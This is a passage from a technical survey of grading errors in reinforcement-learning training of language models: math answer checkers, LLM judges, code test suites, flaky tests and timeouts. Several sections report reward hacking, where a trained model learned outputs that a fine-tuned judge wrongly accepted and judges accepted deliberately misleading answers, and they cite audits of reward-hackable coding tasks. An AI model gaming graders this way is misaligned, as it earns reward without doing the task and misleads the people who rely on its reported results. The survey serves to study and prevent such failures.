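| general-verifier (1.5B) | 82.7% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

Changing the grader changed scores by less than two points on DeepScaleR but by 22 points on Principia. On Principia, training with the grader that had 82.7% agreement made the model worse, while training with the one that had 6.0% agreement improved it slightly.

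Math-Verify scored badly partly because the test cases were all ones where it disagreed with OpenAI's o3, which was usually right. Its published precision and recall imply that it rejected 70 correct answers and accepted 88 wrong ones. A hybrid grader would also accept those 88, because its judge sees only the answers that Math-Verify rejects. For complex answers like these, it may be safer to let a strong judge grade everything.

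Accuracy also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. General-verifier and GPT-OSS-120B recognised nearly the same share of correct answers, 93% and 92%. But the precision figures imply that general-verifier accepted about 14 of roughly 93 wrong answers, and GPT-OSS-120B only 2. The paper suggests that even a slightly imperfect grader can do serious damage. The damage seems to come more specifically from false positives, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

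The most important reason is that the model's responses change during training, so grading errors that are rare in a fixed test set can become common. If a wrong answer is the only one rewarded in a group of eight rollouts, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, which makes the model more likely to write similar answers.

A judge's accuracy is still a rough guide to whether training with it will help. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the model worse than before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it. General-verifier's result on Principia is consistent with this.

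### Judges that accept too much

Cai and colleagues tested a language model as a grader on MATH-500. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives J = 0.50. The rule-based grader in the same test had a J of about 0.90.

Using that judge to check the answers those rules reject would not help. If its error rates were the same on these answers, the combined false-negative rate would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but the false-positive rate would rise from 0 to 33.6%, leaving J at about 0.65. The judge would probably reject more of the correct answers than this estimate assumes, since the answers that reach it are harder cases. A hybrid therefore limits the harm from a judge's false negatives but not from its false positives on rejected answers.

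Some model-based graders reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although the wrong responses in that test were artificial. Developers have to measure which error is more common for each judge, and they often don't report it. According to the survey, TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported.

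Fine-tuning a judge can make the problem worse even as its test scores improve. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B judge from their successful run on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. Its average precision on the rejections rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then repeated the DeepScaleR training with the new judge and, at each checkpoint, had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions to check whether the rewards were deserved.

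The training reward and GPT-4o's grades stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply towards the end of the run. The model had learned to write responses that the judge wrongly accepted. The model's best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 for rules alone. On Skywork-OR1, training with the fine-tuned judge gave a score of 55.5, against 58.7 with the rules. On the science data, the model trained with this judge scored 35.9, slightly below its score before training.

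The original judge caused no such divergence in training, although it also accepted many deliberately misleading answers in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model they trained was too weak to find the judge's flaws. If so, a judge that works well when training one model may fail when training a stronger one.

### Reasoning first or verdict only

Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others, such as xVerify and TinyV, output only the verdict. The measured benefit of reasoning is small, though it should help with answers that need a calculation. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason first, its accuracy on math questions rose from 95.8% to 95.9% on one test set and fell slightly on another. The cost rose by 54%. Xu and colleagues trained a version of TinyV that reasons first, but left it out of their main experiments because it slowed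 training too much.

Verdict-only judges also seem harder to exploit. In tests by Huang and colleagues, two versions of xVerify accepted misleading answers about 1% of the time or less on the main types of attack. The rate was often far higher for judges that reasoned first. They argue that a misleading answer can influence the reasoning and therefore the verdict. They then trained a model using the 3B xVerify to check answers that Math-Verify rejected. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout, and the model's AIME 2024 score reached 21.7, slightly higher than in their other DeepScaleR runs.

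This makes a small verdict-only judge the better default for ordinary math training. The evidence that the output format explains the difference is weaker, because xVerify was also trained on different data from the judges that reason. A fair test would train two judges on the same examples, one with reasoning and one without, and use each to provide the reward.

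## Test suites that accept wrong programs or reject right ones

Code rarely needs a language model as a judge, because a computer can run a program and check the result. For a competition problem, each test has an input and an expected output, and the harness runs the model's program on the input and compares what it prints with the expected output. For smaller exercises, a test usually calls a function and checks the value it returns. Either way, the grade depends only on how the program behaves on the suite's inputs and whether the expected outputs are right.

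### From test results to a reward

A program usually gets the full reward only if it passes every test. For example, *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for passing all tests and −1 for anything else, so a program that passes 39 of 40 tests gets the same −1 as one that doesn't run.

Under this rule, a single bad test can reject every correct program. If each of m tests wrongly rejects a correct program with probability e, and the tests err independently, the suite rejects that program with probability

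$$1-(1-e)^m$$

Similarly, if each test catches a particular wrong program with probability c, the suite accepts that program with probability (1 − c)^m. The table uses e = 1% and c = 5%.

| Tests in the suite | Chance of rejecting the correct program | Chance of accepting the wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 85.7% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.6% |

Adding tests lowers the false-positive rate, but it also raises the false-negative rate unless all the new tests are sound. In practice, tests aren't independent. A hundred random inputs may all miss the same bug, and bad tests tend to cluster in particular problems, so some suites reject nearly every correct program while others reject none.

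Some developers instead set the reward to the fraction of tests passed. A correct program that fails one bad test out of 40 then still gets a reward of 0.975. But wrong programs also get partial reward. If the answer to a problem is always Yes or No, a program that prints No every time may get about half the full reward.

### Wrong and slow programs that pass

Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the model's program starts with a best value of 0 and updates it whenever it finds a larger number. The program fails only if every number in the list is negative. A thousand random lists of positive and negative numbers may miss the bug, but the list −5, −2 exposes it.

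Tests can also accept programs that are too slow for a competition problem's time limit. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the lengths of the paths from every node in a tree to the root. A naive program walks each path edge by edge. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, the paths are short. If they average a dozen edges, the program does about 1.2 million additions and finishes quickly. If the tree is a single chain, it does about 5 billion. A good program reuses the distance already calculated for each node's parent and needs about 100,000 additions for either tree. Only a test with a long chain, or something close to it, separates the two programs.

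Early code datasets often had few tests per problem. HumanEval averages fewer than eight, and Gupta and Joshi report that expanding its tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%.

The best-known early attempt to fix this came with AlphaCode, DeepMind's competition-programming system. In 2022 DeepMind released CodeContests, a dataset of more than 13,000 problems. Competition sites don't publish their longer tests in full, so DeepMind made new inputs by mutating existing ones, for instance by changing an integer slightly or swapping characters. It kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all printed the same output for it.

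To check the result, they picked 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved and examined one accepted program for each. With the original tests, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. After they added tests and removed the problems that still had too few, 4% were wrong.

These figures are usually called false-positive rates, but their denominator is accepted programs, so they are really one minus precision. They depend heavily on the model, which was weak and had up to a million attempts at each problem. The 4% is also just two programs out of 50. A further 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow. (He and colleagues give 46% for slow programs, which includes the wrong ones.)

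The 4% comes from the validation problems. The developers didn't remove problems with few tests from the training set, which averaged about 79 added tests per problem, compared with 190 in the validation set. The training suites that would provide rewards were probably worse than the 4% suggests.

### Right programs that fail

The mutated tests created a new problem by rejecting some correct programs. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the CodeContests tests on programs that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions (29%), the tests rejected at least one of these programs. The 29% is not a false-negative rate, because a problem counts even if its tests reject only one of many listed programs.

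Brown and colleagues found two reasons that tests reject correct programs. First, some mutated inputs break the rules of the problem, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive integer. A correct program doesn't need to handle such inputs, so it may crash or print anything. Second, some problems have several right answers, but their tests accept only one.

A scheduling problem might ask for an order of three tasks in which task 1 must come first. Both `1 2 3` and `1 3 2` are valid, but if the stored output is `1 2 3`, a text comparison rejects a program that prints `1 3 2`. Storing every valid order becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, because ten tasks with no ordering rules can go in 3,628,800 orders.

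A custom checker solves this by testing whether the output is valid instead of comparing it with a stored answer:

```python
def check(n, rules, output):
    try:
        order = [int(x) for x in output.split()]
    except ValueError:
        return False
    if sorted(order) != list(range(1, n + 1)):
        return False
    place = {task: i for i, task in enumerate(order)}
    return all(place[a] < place[b] for a, b in rules)
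```

The function first checks that the output lists every task exactly once, then that task a comes before task b for every rule (a, b). It accepts both valid orders and rejects `2 1 3`. The first check is easy to forget, but a checker that only looked for broken rules among the tasks listed would accept an empty output, because it breaks none.

In the same problem, a mutation could make the input invalid by adding a rule that task 2 must come before task 1, which leaves no valid order. The checker above would then reject every program. A text comparison would reward programs that happen to fail in the same way as the one that produced the stored output.

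Many problems need custom checkers. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large competition site, have several valid outputs, and He and colleagues needed special comparison functions for 25.4% of the problems in their dataset.

Even a problem with one correct answer may need a checker that tolerates formatting differences. A strict text comparison rejects output that prints `YES` instead of `Yes`, adds a line break, or gives 0.333333 instead of 0.33333333. Wang and colleagues provide ready-made checkers for such cases, including one that ignores the case of yes/no answers, one that ignores spacing, and three for decimals with tolerances from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹. Integers get an exact comparison, which rejects the off-by-one errors that some math graders accept.

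### Rebuilding the tests in CodeContests

CodeContests+ drops about 1,900 unsuitable problems from CodeContests and replaces all the tests for the rest. Wang and colleagues had language models write up to three programs for each problem.

The generator is a program that produces inputs of a requested size and type, such as a small random graph or the largest graph allowed. The model writes a program instead of the tests themselves because no model can print out a graph with a million nodes. A known correct solution then computes the expected outputs. The validator checks each input against the limits in the problem statement and reports any violation to the model so that it can revise the generator. The checker judges the outputs, and the model writes a new one only if no ready-made checker fits.

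Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million mutated tests in the original dataset, and only 67.1% passed. Running the validators on the sample inputs from the problem statements exposes those that are too strict, but no automatic check catches those that overlook a constraint. The checkers err mostly by rejecting correct outputs.

To measure both error rates, the team used 1.72 million submissions by human contestants, which the competition sites had already marked right or wrong. The submissions covered 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each. For every problem, the team calculated the share of correct submissions that the tests accept (the true-positive rate, or recall) and the share of incorrect submissions that they reject (the true-negative rate).

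In the original dataset, the test suites for more than 4,000 problems accepted at most 10% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. Because these suites reject almost everything, J is close to zero and the problems are nearly useless for training.

Wang and colleagues counted the problems on which both rates reached 90%. CodeContests+ had over 80% more of these problems than the original, with an average of 25 tests per problem instead of 101. With 98 tests per problem, it had almost twice as many.

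They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each set of tests and evaluated it on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems. The new tests raised the score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between training runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of rejecting more wrong programs from the benefit of making thousands of problems solvable again. The second may well be larger, because the old tests for so many problems rejected nearly every correct submission.

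### Tests aimed at particular mistakes

A valid test is useful only if some wrong program fails it. He et al. therefore had a language model describe flawed solutions to each problem, such as a brute-force search, and write generators for inputs that would make them fail. They combined these with random inputs and small inputs that the model wrote directly. If a problem has only a few possible outputs, such as Yes and No, separate generators replace the ordinary random one so that every output appears. To get the expected outputs, they ran up to eight human-written solutions and required two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

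The HardTests dataset has 26,600 problems. On programs written by language models, its tests averaged 11.22 percentage points higher in precision and about 11 points higher in recall than existing tests. On harder problems, the gap in precision reached 40 points.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) creates tests aimed at individual programs. It starts with a submission that passes the existing tests but that the competition site rejected. A language model reads the code, runs small experiments to find the bug, and writes a generator for an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it is valid, a known correct solution handles it, and the target program fails on it. Before looking for these inputs, the system attacks its own validator and checker with misleading examples and repairs both.

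The table gives their results for 2,000 problems, half of which need a custom checker. TACO is an older dataset whose test inputs come directly from a language model. The columns on wrong and correct programs show false-positive and false-negative rates, respectively.

| Tests | Valid inputs | Wrong accepted, ordinary problems | Correct rejected, ordinary problems | Wrong accepted, custom checker | Correct rejected, custom checker |
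|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 23.7% | 1.0% | 22.3% | 15.3% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 24.6% | 13.4% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 16.3% | 3.5% | 14.5% | 17.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 14.3% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | 100% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.6% |

The 1.0% for CodeContests looks far better than the results from Wang and colleagues because Shi and colleagues removed all invalid inputs before measuring error rates. They also applied their own repaired checkers to every dataset. The table therefore compares how well the valid tests find bugs, and on that measure HardTests is barely better than CodeContests. The large gain in precision for HardTests was measured on programs written by models, while the table's figures come from human submissions.

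Invalid tests can also make a weak suite look stronger than it is. When Shi and colleagues removed invalid tests from CodeContests+, the share of wrong programs rejected on problems with custom checkers fell from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had failed only on inputs that no program needed to handle. The drop was tiny since CodeContests+ had few invalid tests left, but it could be larger for a dataset in which a third of the tests are invalid.

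CodeHacker's tests cut the false-positive rate to about 4%. They were built to break known wrong submissions, so if the measurement includes those submissions, the rate will be higher for programs the system has never seen. Expert programmers checked 600 of the new tests and found none invalid, which puts the true rate of invalid tests below about 0.5%.

With stronger models, a smaller share of accepted programs is wrong. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 83.3% to 81.6% under the stricter tests, so about 2% of its accepted programs were wrong. Qwen3-32B's score without a thinking phase fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its accepted programs were wrong. Both rates are far below the 62% from AlphaCode's time, though the tests had improved as well as the models.

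In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (August 2026) used nearly correct programs to build tests. They had a model write many solutions and kept those that passed some but not all of the existing tests. Each new test had to make at least one of these programs fail. They then grouped the tests by which programs each one caught and chose tests from different groups, to avoid having many that find the same bug.

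Validators rejected about 30% of the raw tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of the remaining tests were invalid. Zhang and colleagues therefore also changed the reward. A program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes.

The small partial reward can keep a problem useful for training even if one of its tests is wrong. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct but fail one invalid test out of 40, and the other six pass only half the tests. Under the all-or-nothing rule, all eight earn 0 and the group contributes nothing to training. With partial credit, the correct programs earn 0.0975 and the others 0.05. GRPO scales up this small gap, as it does with small format rewards, so the correct programs get the same advantage as if the grader had marked them correct. If none of the eight is correct, the best of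 the wrong programs gets a positive advantage instead.

Qwen3-32B scored 68.39 on LiveCodeBench after training with the new tests and reward, compared with 65.41 after training with CodeContests+ tests and an all-or-nothing reward. Most of the gain came from the tests, since the new tests with the all-or-nothing reward gave 67.84. In the same comparison, which used about 40 tests per problem for every method, training with HardTests gave 65.25 and training with tests written directly by a language model gave 65.75. Better generators and validators therefore don't always produce a better model, even if they produce better tests.

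### Tests for software repair

In software-repair tasks, the model changes an existing project to fix a reported bug, and the project's tests decide the reward. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of such bugs, accepted a wrong patch written by one language model. With a stronger model writing the patches, the figure was 57.8%. These figures come from Rajan's November revision and replace the June figure of 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi quote. The new figures are shares of tasks that accept at least one wrong patch, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary wrong patch earns a reward.

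The tests in many repair tasks also reject correct patches. In the audit of SWE-Gym tasks described earlier, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* required evidence from running code, such as a different fix that followed the task description but failed the tests. Models from two companies both confirmed 963 of the 1,091 faulty tasks. Some test suites also pass a patch on one run and fail the same patch on another, a problem that needs separate treatment.

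### Training on weak tests

The studies above changed the tests in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how accepting wrong programs affects a model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, July 2026) isolated the choice of test suite. It used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests for each of the same exercises.

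Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 exercises. One was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extended ones, with everything else the same. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang then scored both sets of models with extended tests on 292 other exercises, using a main analysis fixed in advance.

Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extended tests, but scores on new exercises were nearly the same. Models trained with the extended tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand that a loss of under 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the result is well within that margin.

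The 1.5-point margin is generous, however, because training raised scores on held-out MBPP exercises by only 2.3 to 2.9 points in total. A loss of 1.5 points would have erased more than half of that gain, and even the upper end of the interval, 0.74 points, would be roughly a quarter to a third of it. Because scores rose so little in either case, the experiment had limited room to show harm.

#### How many false positives were real

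Zhang counted a rewarded program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The main runs produced 2,821 of these, and Zhang classified all of them using written rules. Of these programs, 47.57% were wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The rest failed because of faults in the extended tests, inputs that the exercise didn't allow, differences in convention, or time and memory limits. The share of wrong programs was 68.84% under an earlier version of the rules, and it fell as Zhang found more failures that weren't the model's fault.

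In this experiment, the original tests accepted some wrong programs and the extended tests rejected some correct ones, so part of the 8.37-point difference was reward the model had earned with correct programs. The experiment also used the extended tests to score the final models, which may have slightly favored the models trained to satisfy those tests.

Results were similar for two other small models. The share that was truly wrong was 45.37% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and 62.78% for Llama-3.2-1B, though the Llama figure was checked less thoroughly.

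#### Predicting where the tests would fail

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and ran both test suites on them. An exercise's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extended tests among those that pass the original ones. This audit takes little compute, and it predicted quite well which exercises would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the main model and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two. On the 77 exercises that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

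Both sides of this correlation come from the same pair of test suites. The correlation shows that the model kept failing in the same places, but it doesn't show that the audit finds real bugs. About half of what the audit flagged wasn't a real bug. The audit is still a good way to decide which tests to inspect first. Eighteen of the 250 exercises produced about half of the false positives, although the extended tests were at fault for some of those exercises. The audit also needs a second, stronger suite, which many datasets don't have.

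#### Why the damage was small

The weak tests sometimes reinforced wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that the extended tests rejected. Yet the share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

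Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, which suggests that the model hadn't settled on one trick. Further runs of 800 steps with the two other models also showed no growth in false positives, though for Llama this check would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

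These results come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, solving exercises that take a few lines of code. A stronger model might exploit weak tests in ways these models did not, and longer programs leave more behavior untested. The results also don't conflict with the gains from CodeContests+. MBPP's original tests mostly erred by accepting wrong programs, while the tests for thousands of CodeContests problems rejected nearly every correct program and left the model almost nothing to learn from.

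## Timeouts, crashes and flaky tests

Some grading failures produce no verdict, and others produce inconsistent verdicts when the same response is graded more than once. The training algorithm still needs a number for every rollout, so whatever value the code returns after a failure becomes the reward.

### When a math grader returns nothing

A math parser may throw an exception on notation it can't read, as the cascade in Xin's audit did on every set. A comparison can also run almost indefinitely, because simplification is slow or because a long, repetitive response makes a regular expression try a huge number of possible matches. According to a comment in verl's code, its simplest reward manager scores responses one at a time, so a single slow comparison stops the whole training run.

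Time limits are supposed to prevent this, but they can fail too. Math-Verify uses an operating system alarm signal to interrupt a comparison that runs too long. Python allows only a program's main thread to set up such an alarm, but verl calls its scoring functions from worker threads, where setting the alarm raises an exception. If the surrounding code catches every exception and returns 0, all answers earn 0, even correct ones. This probably explains a bug report that Math-Verify rewards were 0 in verl's asynchronous mode.

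verl's developers needed several attempts to fix the problem. In December 2025, yyDing1 (2025) proposed a reward manager that scores responses in separate processes, each with its own main thread. Another change simply turned off Math-Verify's time limits. That stopped the exceptions, but a worker could then hang indefinitely on a difficult response, as MaxwellJryao, in *[reward] fix*, points out. MaxwellJryao's own fix, still open in April 2026, runs Math-Verify in a subprocess, where the alarm works, and adds an outer limit of 30 seconds.

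An automated review of that fix found that the function would also silently return 0 for every answer if Math-Verify wasn't installed, because it caught the resulting error. MaxwellJryao then changed the code to log exceptions.

As of July 2026, verl's simplest reward manager has its own time limit, which is off by default. When the limit expires, the manager assigns a reward of 0. The limit relies on the alarm signal, so it has no effect outside the main thread.

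Xin ran every comparison in an isolated subprocess with a five-second limit and recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Otherwise, a grader that crashed on every input would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

### When a correct program fails its tests

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Flaky tests were a known problem long before anyone used tests as rewards. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that about 16% of Google's tests were flaky. The table lists common causes and how each can make a correct program fail.

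| Cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Overloaded sandbox | Other rollouts use the processor, and the program runs past its time limit |
| Memory limit | The operating system kills the program |
| Network call | A web service is down, or a package has changed since the task was written |
| Time zone or date | The test expects the local time of its author's computer |
| Random seed | A randomized test draws an unusual value |
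| Set order | Python lists the items of a set in a different order on each run |
| Dependent tests | One test needs a file that another test creates, and they run in the wrong order |

An infrastructure fault can also make a grader reject every program. Verl-SWE-RL's *Rewards & Throughput*, the troubleshooting page of a project that trains models on software repair, describes a run in which all rewards were 0 even though the model's own tests appeared to pass. Each task needed to download a code repository, but the sandboxes had no access to GitHub, and the system logged only a warning when the download failed. The grader then couldn't import the code that reads test results, so the test script exited with an error and wrote a reward of 0.

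The developers solved this by downloading the repository once, at a fixed version, and attaching the copy to every sandbox. They also recommend checking the test output for a line that appears only if the results parser has loaded.

The same page describes a gradual slowdown in starting sandboxes. Training constantly created and deleted them, and each deletion left some data behind in the Linux kernel. Start-up time rose from about 30 seconds to 145. If a task's time limit includes start-up, correct programs will begin to fail late in the run, and the reward curve will look as if the model were getting worse.

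### What the reward code does next

After a failure, the reward code can assign a reward of 0 or 1, try again, or drop the rollout from its group. The best choice depends on whether the reference answer, the infrastructure or the response caused the failure.

Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, used to give a reward of 1 whenever it couldn't parse the reference answer. The reward was meant "to skip this example", according to a code comment quoted in *Fail to parse gold solution* (Lynnzake, 2025).

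In GRPO, giving a reward of 1 when the reference can't be parsed partly works. Every rollout on that prompt earns 1, so every advantage is zero. A constant reward of 0 or 0.5 would have the same effect. But the 1s make the average reward too high, and if the developer adds a format reward, which rollouts on that prompt gain probability depends only on format. In PPO, which doesn't compare rollouts within a group, a reward of 1 can reinforce whatever the model wrote.

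The bug probably affected many prompts, because Open-R1 looked only for LaTeX in the reference and could fail to parse a plain 6. A model could therefore seem accurate at the start of training because the grader couldn't parse the references. *Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025), merged on April 1, 2025, made the parser accept plain numbers. It also replaced the reward of 1 for unparseable references with `None`, which removes the rollout from the loss, and corrected the order of the arguments to Math-Verify. Hugging Face's training library TRL now also returns `None` when it can't parse a reference.

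Some users had wanted a different default. In *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable Go…*, agulati18 proposed a reward of 0.5 for examples with unreadable references, arguing that skipping them makes a model look better if they are also the hardest. The argument is good for reported accuracy but weak for training, because the code can leave these examples out of the loss and still report how many there were. One pass over the references is enough to find all the unreadable ones, and a reviewer of lewtun's fix suggested the simpler solution of removing them from the dataset before training.

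**Infrastructure failures.** A sandbox failure isn't evidence that the program is wrong, so the grader should retry and drop the rollout if the sandbox keeps failing. Suppose three programs in a group of eight are correct, but the sandbox running one of them crashes. If the grader gives that program a reward of 0, its advantage is about −0.58, the same as for the five wrong programs. If the grader drops it, the other two correct programs get about +1.58, the wrong ones get about −0.63, and the dropped program doesn't affect the update.

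This works only if the harness can distinguish a dead sandbox from a failed test. Many graders don't separate grading failures from wrong answers. inclusionAI's AReaL library scores a timeout, a dead process and any other exception as 0. Ding's *Reward Loop*, part of verl's documentation, gives an example of a model-based grader that expects the last paragraph of the judge's reply to be a bare integer and returns 0 otherwise. If the judge accepts an answer but ends its reply with "Score: 1", the model still gets 0.

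**Failures the response causes.** If a program loops forever, or a math answer is a tower of exponents that no parser can expand, the reward should usually be 0. Dropping these rollouts would favor responses that crash the grader over ordinary wrong answers, because in a group with some correct answers, a wrong answer gets a negative advantage and a dropped rollout gets none. A reward of 1 would be much worse, since the model could learn to earn full reward by writing such responses.

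Assigning a reward of 0 after a timeout penalizes correct answers that are slow to check. A developer can find these cases by logging timeouts separately and rerunning a sample of them with a longer time limit.

### Responses cut off at the length limit

A response that reaches the length limit usually has no final answer, so it earns 0 even if its reasoning was sound. Masking avoids this by leaving the response out of the loss. Gupta and Joshi report that DAPO, the training method behind DAPO-Math-17k, treats the penalty for truncated responses as a source of reward noise. They also report that masking these responses helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long, a result that seems to come from NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron 1.1.

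This is probably because the two limits cut off different responses. A short limit interrupts many solutions that would have ended correctly, and punishing them discourages good reasoning. With a long limit, more of the truncated responses are probably repetitive or no longer making progress, so a reward of 0 is fair. Masking also removes the penalty for not finishing, so a model that has started to ramble isn't trained to stop. verl's reward manager for DAPO instead subtracts a penalty from the reward for overlong responses.

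### The arithmetic of flaky tests

Flaky tests, like invalid ones, cause a longer suite to reject correct programs more often. If a correct program passes each of 50 independent tests with probability 0.995, it passes the whole suite with probability 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.778, so the suite rejects it about 22% of the time.

In GRPO, these false failures add noise even when the model has solved the problem. If all eight programs in a group are correct, their advantages should all be zero, but all eight pass in only about 13% of such groups. If just one fails, it gets an advantage of about −2.65, so the update strongly penalizes a correct program.

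Rerunning the suite helps. If the grader accepts a program that passes at least one of k runs, it rejects a correct program with probability

$$(1-P)^k$$

One rerun lowers the false-negative rate from 22.2% to 4.9%, and a second lowers it to 1.1%. Only rejected programs need another run, so reruns add little computation when most programs pass.

Reruns don't change the grade of a wrong program that always fails some test. But some wrong programs fail only sometimes, for example because two threads occasionally write to the same variable at once, and every rerun gives them another chance to pass. The table compares the correct program above with a wrong one that fails a single test in half of all runs.

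| Rule for accepting a program | Correct program rejected | Unstable wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a single run | 22.2% | 50% |
| Passes at least one of two runs | 4.9% | 75% |
| Passes at least one of three runs | 1.1% | 87.5% |
| Passes at least two of three runs | 12.6% | 50% |
| Passes after one rerun of the failed tests only | 0.1% | 75% |

The last rule, rerunning only the failed tests, takes the least compute and is least likely to reject the correct program, because the same test would have to fail twice. It is more lenient towards a program with several intermittent bugs, since the program never has to pass every test in one run. If two tests each fail half the time, one full rerun accepts the program 44% of the time, and rerunning only the failed tests accepts it 56% of the time.

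The majority rule doesn't raise the acceptance rate of this wrong program, but it still rejects one correct program in eight. For most training runs, rerunning the failed tests once seems the best compromise, except in tasks about concurrency, where unstable behavior may be the bug the model is supposed to fix.

These calculations assume that failures are independent, but an overloaded machine slows every test at once, so an immediate rerun on the same machine will probably fail again. Rerunning on a different machine or after a delay is safer.

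### Removing flaky tasks before training

Developers can find many flaky tasks in advance by running each task's known solution several times. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the known solution to each software-repair task three times, with different random seeds and shuffled test order, and kept the task only if all three runs gave the same results. This removed 166 of 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks (6.8%) and 9.4% of the candidates from SWE-rebench, another collection of repair tasks. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on set order, Python's random hash seed or the computer's time zone.

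Brown and colleagues had earlier found flaky tests in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of repair tasks. Some of those tests occasionally rejected the known solution. Removing the affected problems changed their overall results little.

Three runs miss a lot of flakiness. If the known solution fails 5% of the time, the chance that it fails at least once is only 14% in three runs, compared with 92% in fifty. Even a task as flaky as the 50-test example has a 48% chance of passing all three runs. The 6.8% and 9.4% figures are therefore probably underestimates for the conditions that Li and colleagues tested. However, some of the tasks they removed would cause no problems in a harness that always runs tests in the same order.

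*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used fifty runs to check for flaky tests. The inconsistent results came mostly from calls to external services and from floating-point inaccuracies. Together with other filters, this check reduced 21,336 SWE-rebench tasks to 7,249.

Benchmark developers use similar checks. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) builds each environment three times, runs the known solution three times in separate containers, and keeps only tasks with identical results. A test suite that always rejects the known solution would also produce identical results. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) requires the known solution to pass on every run. According to *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are still broken, some because their tests reject working solutions.

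Rerunning the known solution also can't reveal flakiness that appears only with other solutions. Brown and colleagues describe two problems involving Python sets where the known solutions sort the items and always pass. Some of the models' solutions don't sort them, and pass only when Python happens to list the items in the expected order. If the task requires that order, these solutions are wrong and a pass is a false positive. Otherwise the test is too strict, and a failure caused by the order is a false negative.

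### Freezing the environment

A developer can also remove the sources of variation. Li and colleagues sent all package installations through a mirror that stores fixed versions, so a new release couldn't break a task halfway through training. For the few tasks whose tests send requests over the internet, they recorded every request and response while running the known solution, then replayed the recordings during training. If a request didn't match a recording, they excluded the task.

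Both methods work best for programs that resemble the known solution. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* describes a training environment, Lego-RL, that supplies stored Go modules based on what the known solution uses. A correct patch that needs a different module could fail there, even though it would pass with internet access. Freezing an environment can therefore remove occasional false negatives but introduce others that recur on every run.

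Fixing the random seed has a similar drawback. It makes the order of elements in a set repeatable, so a program that used to pass half the time will now always pass or always fail. The rewards become stable but may be consistently wrong.

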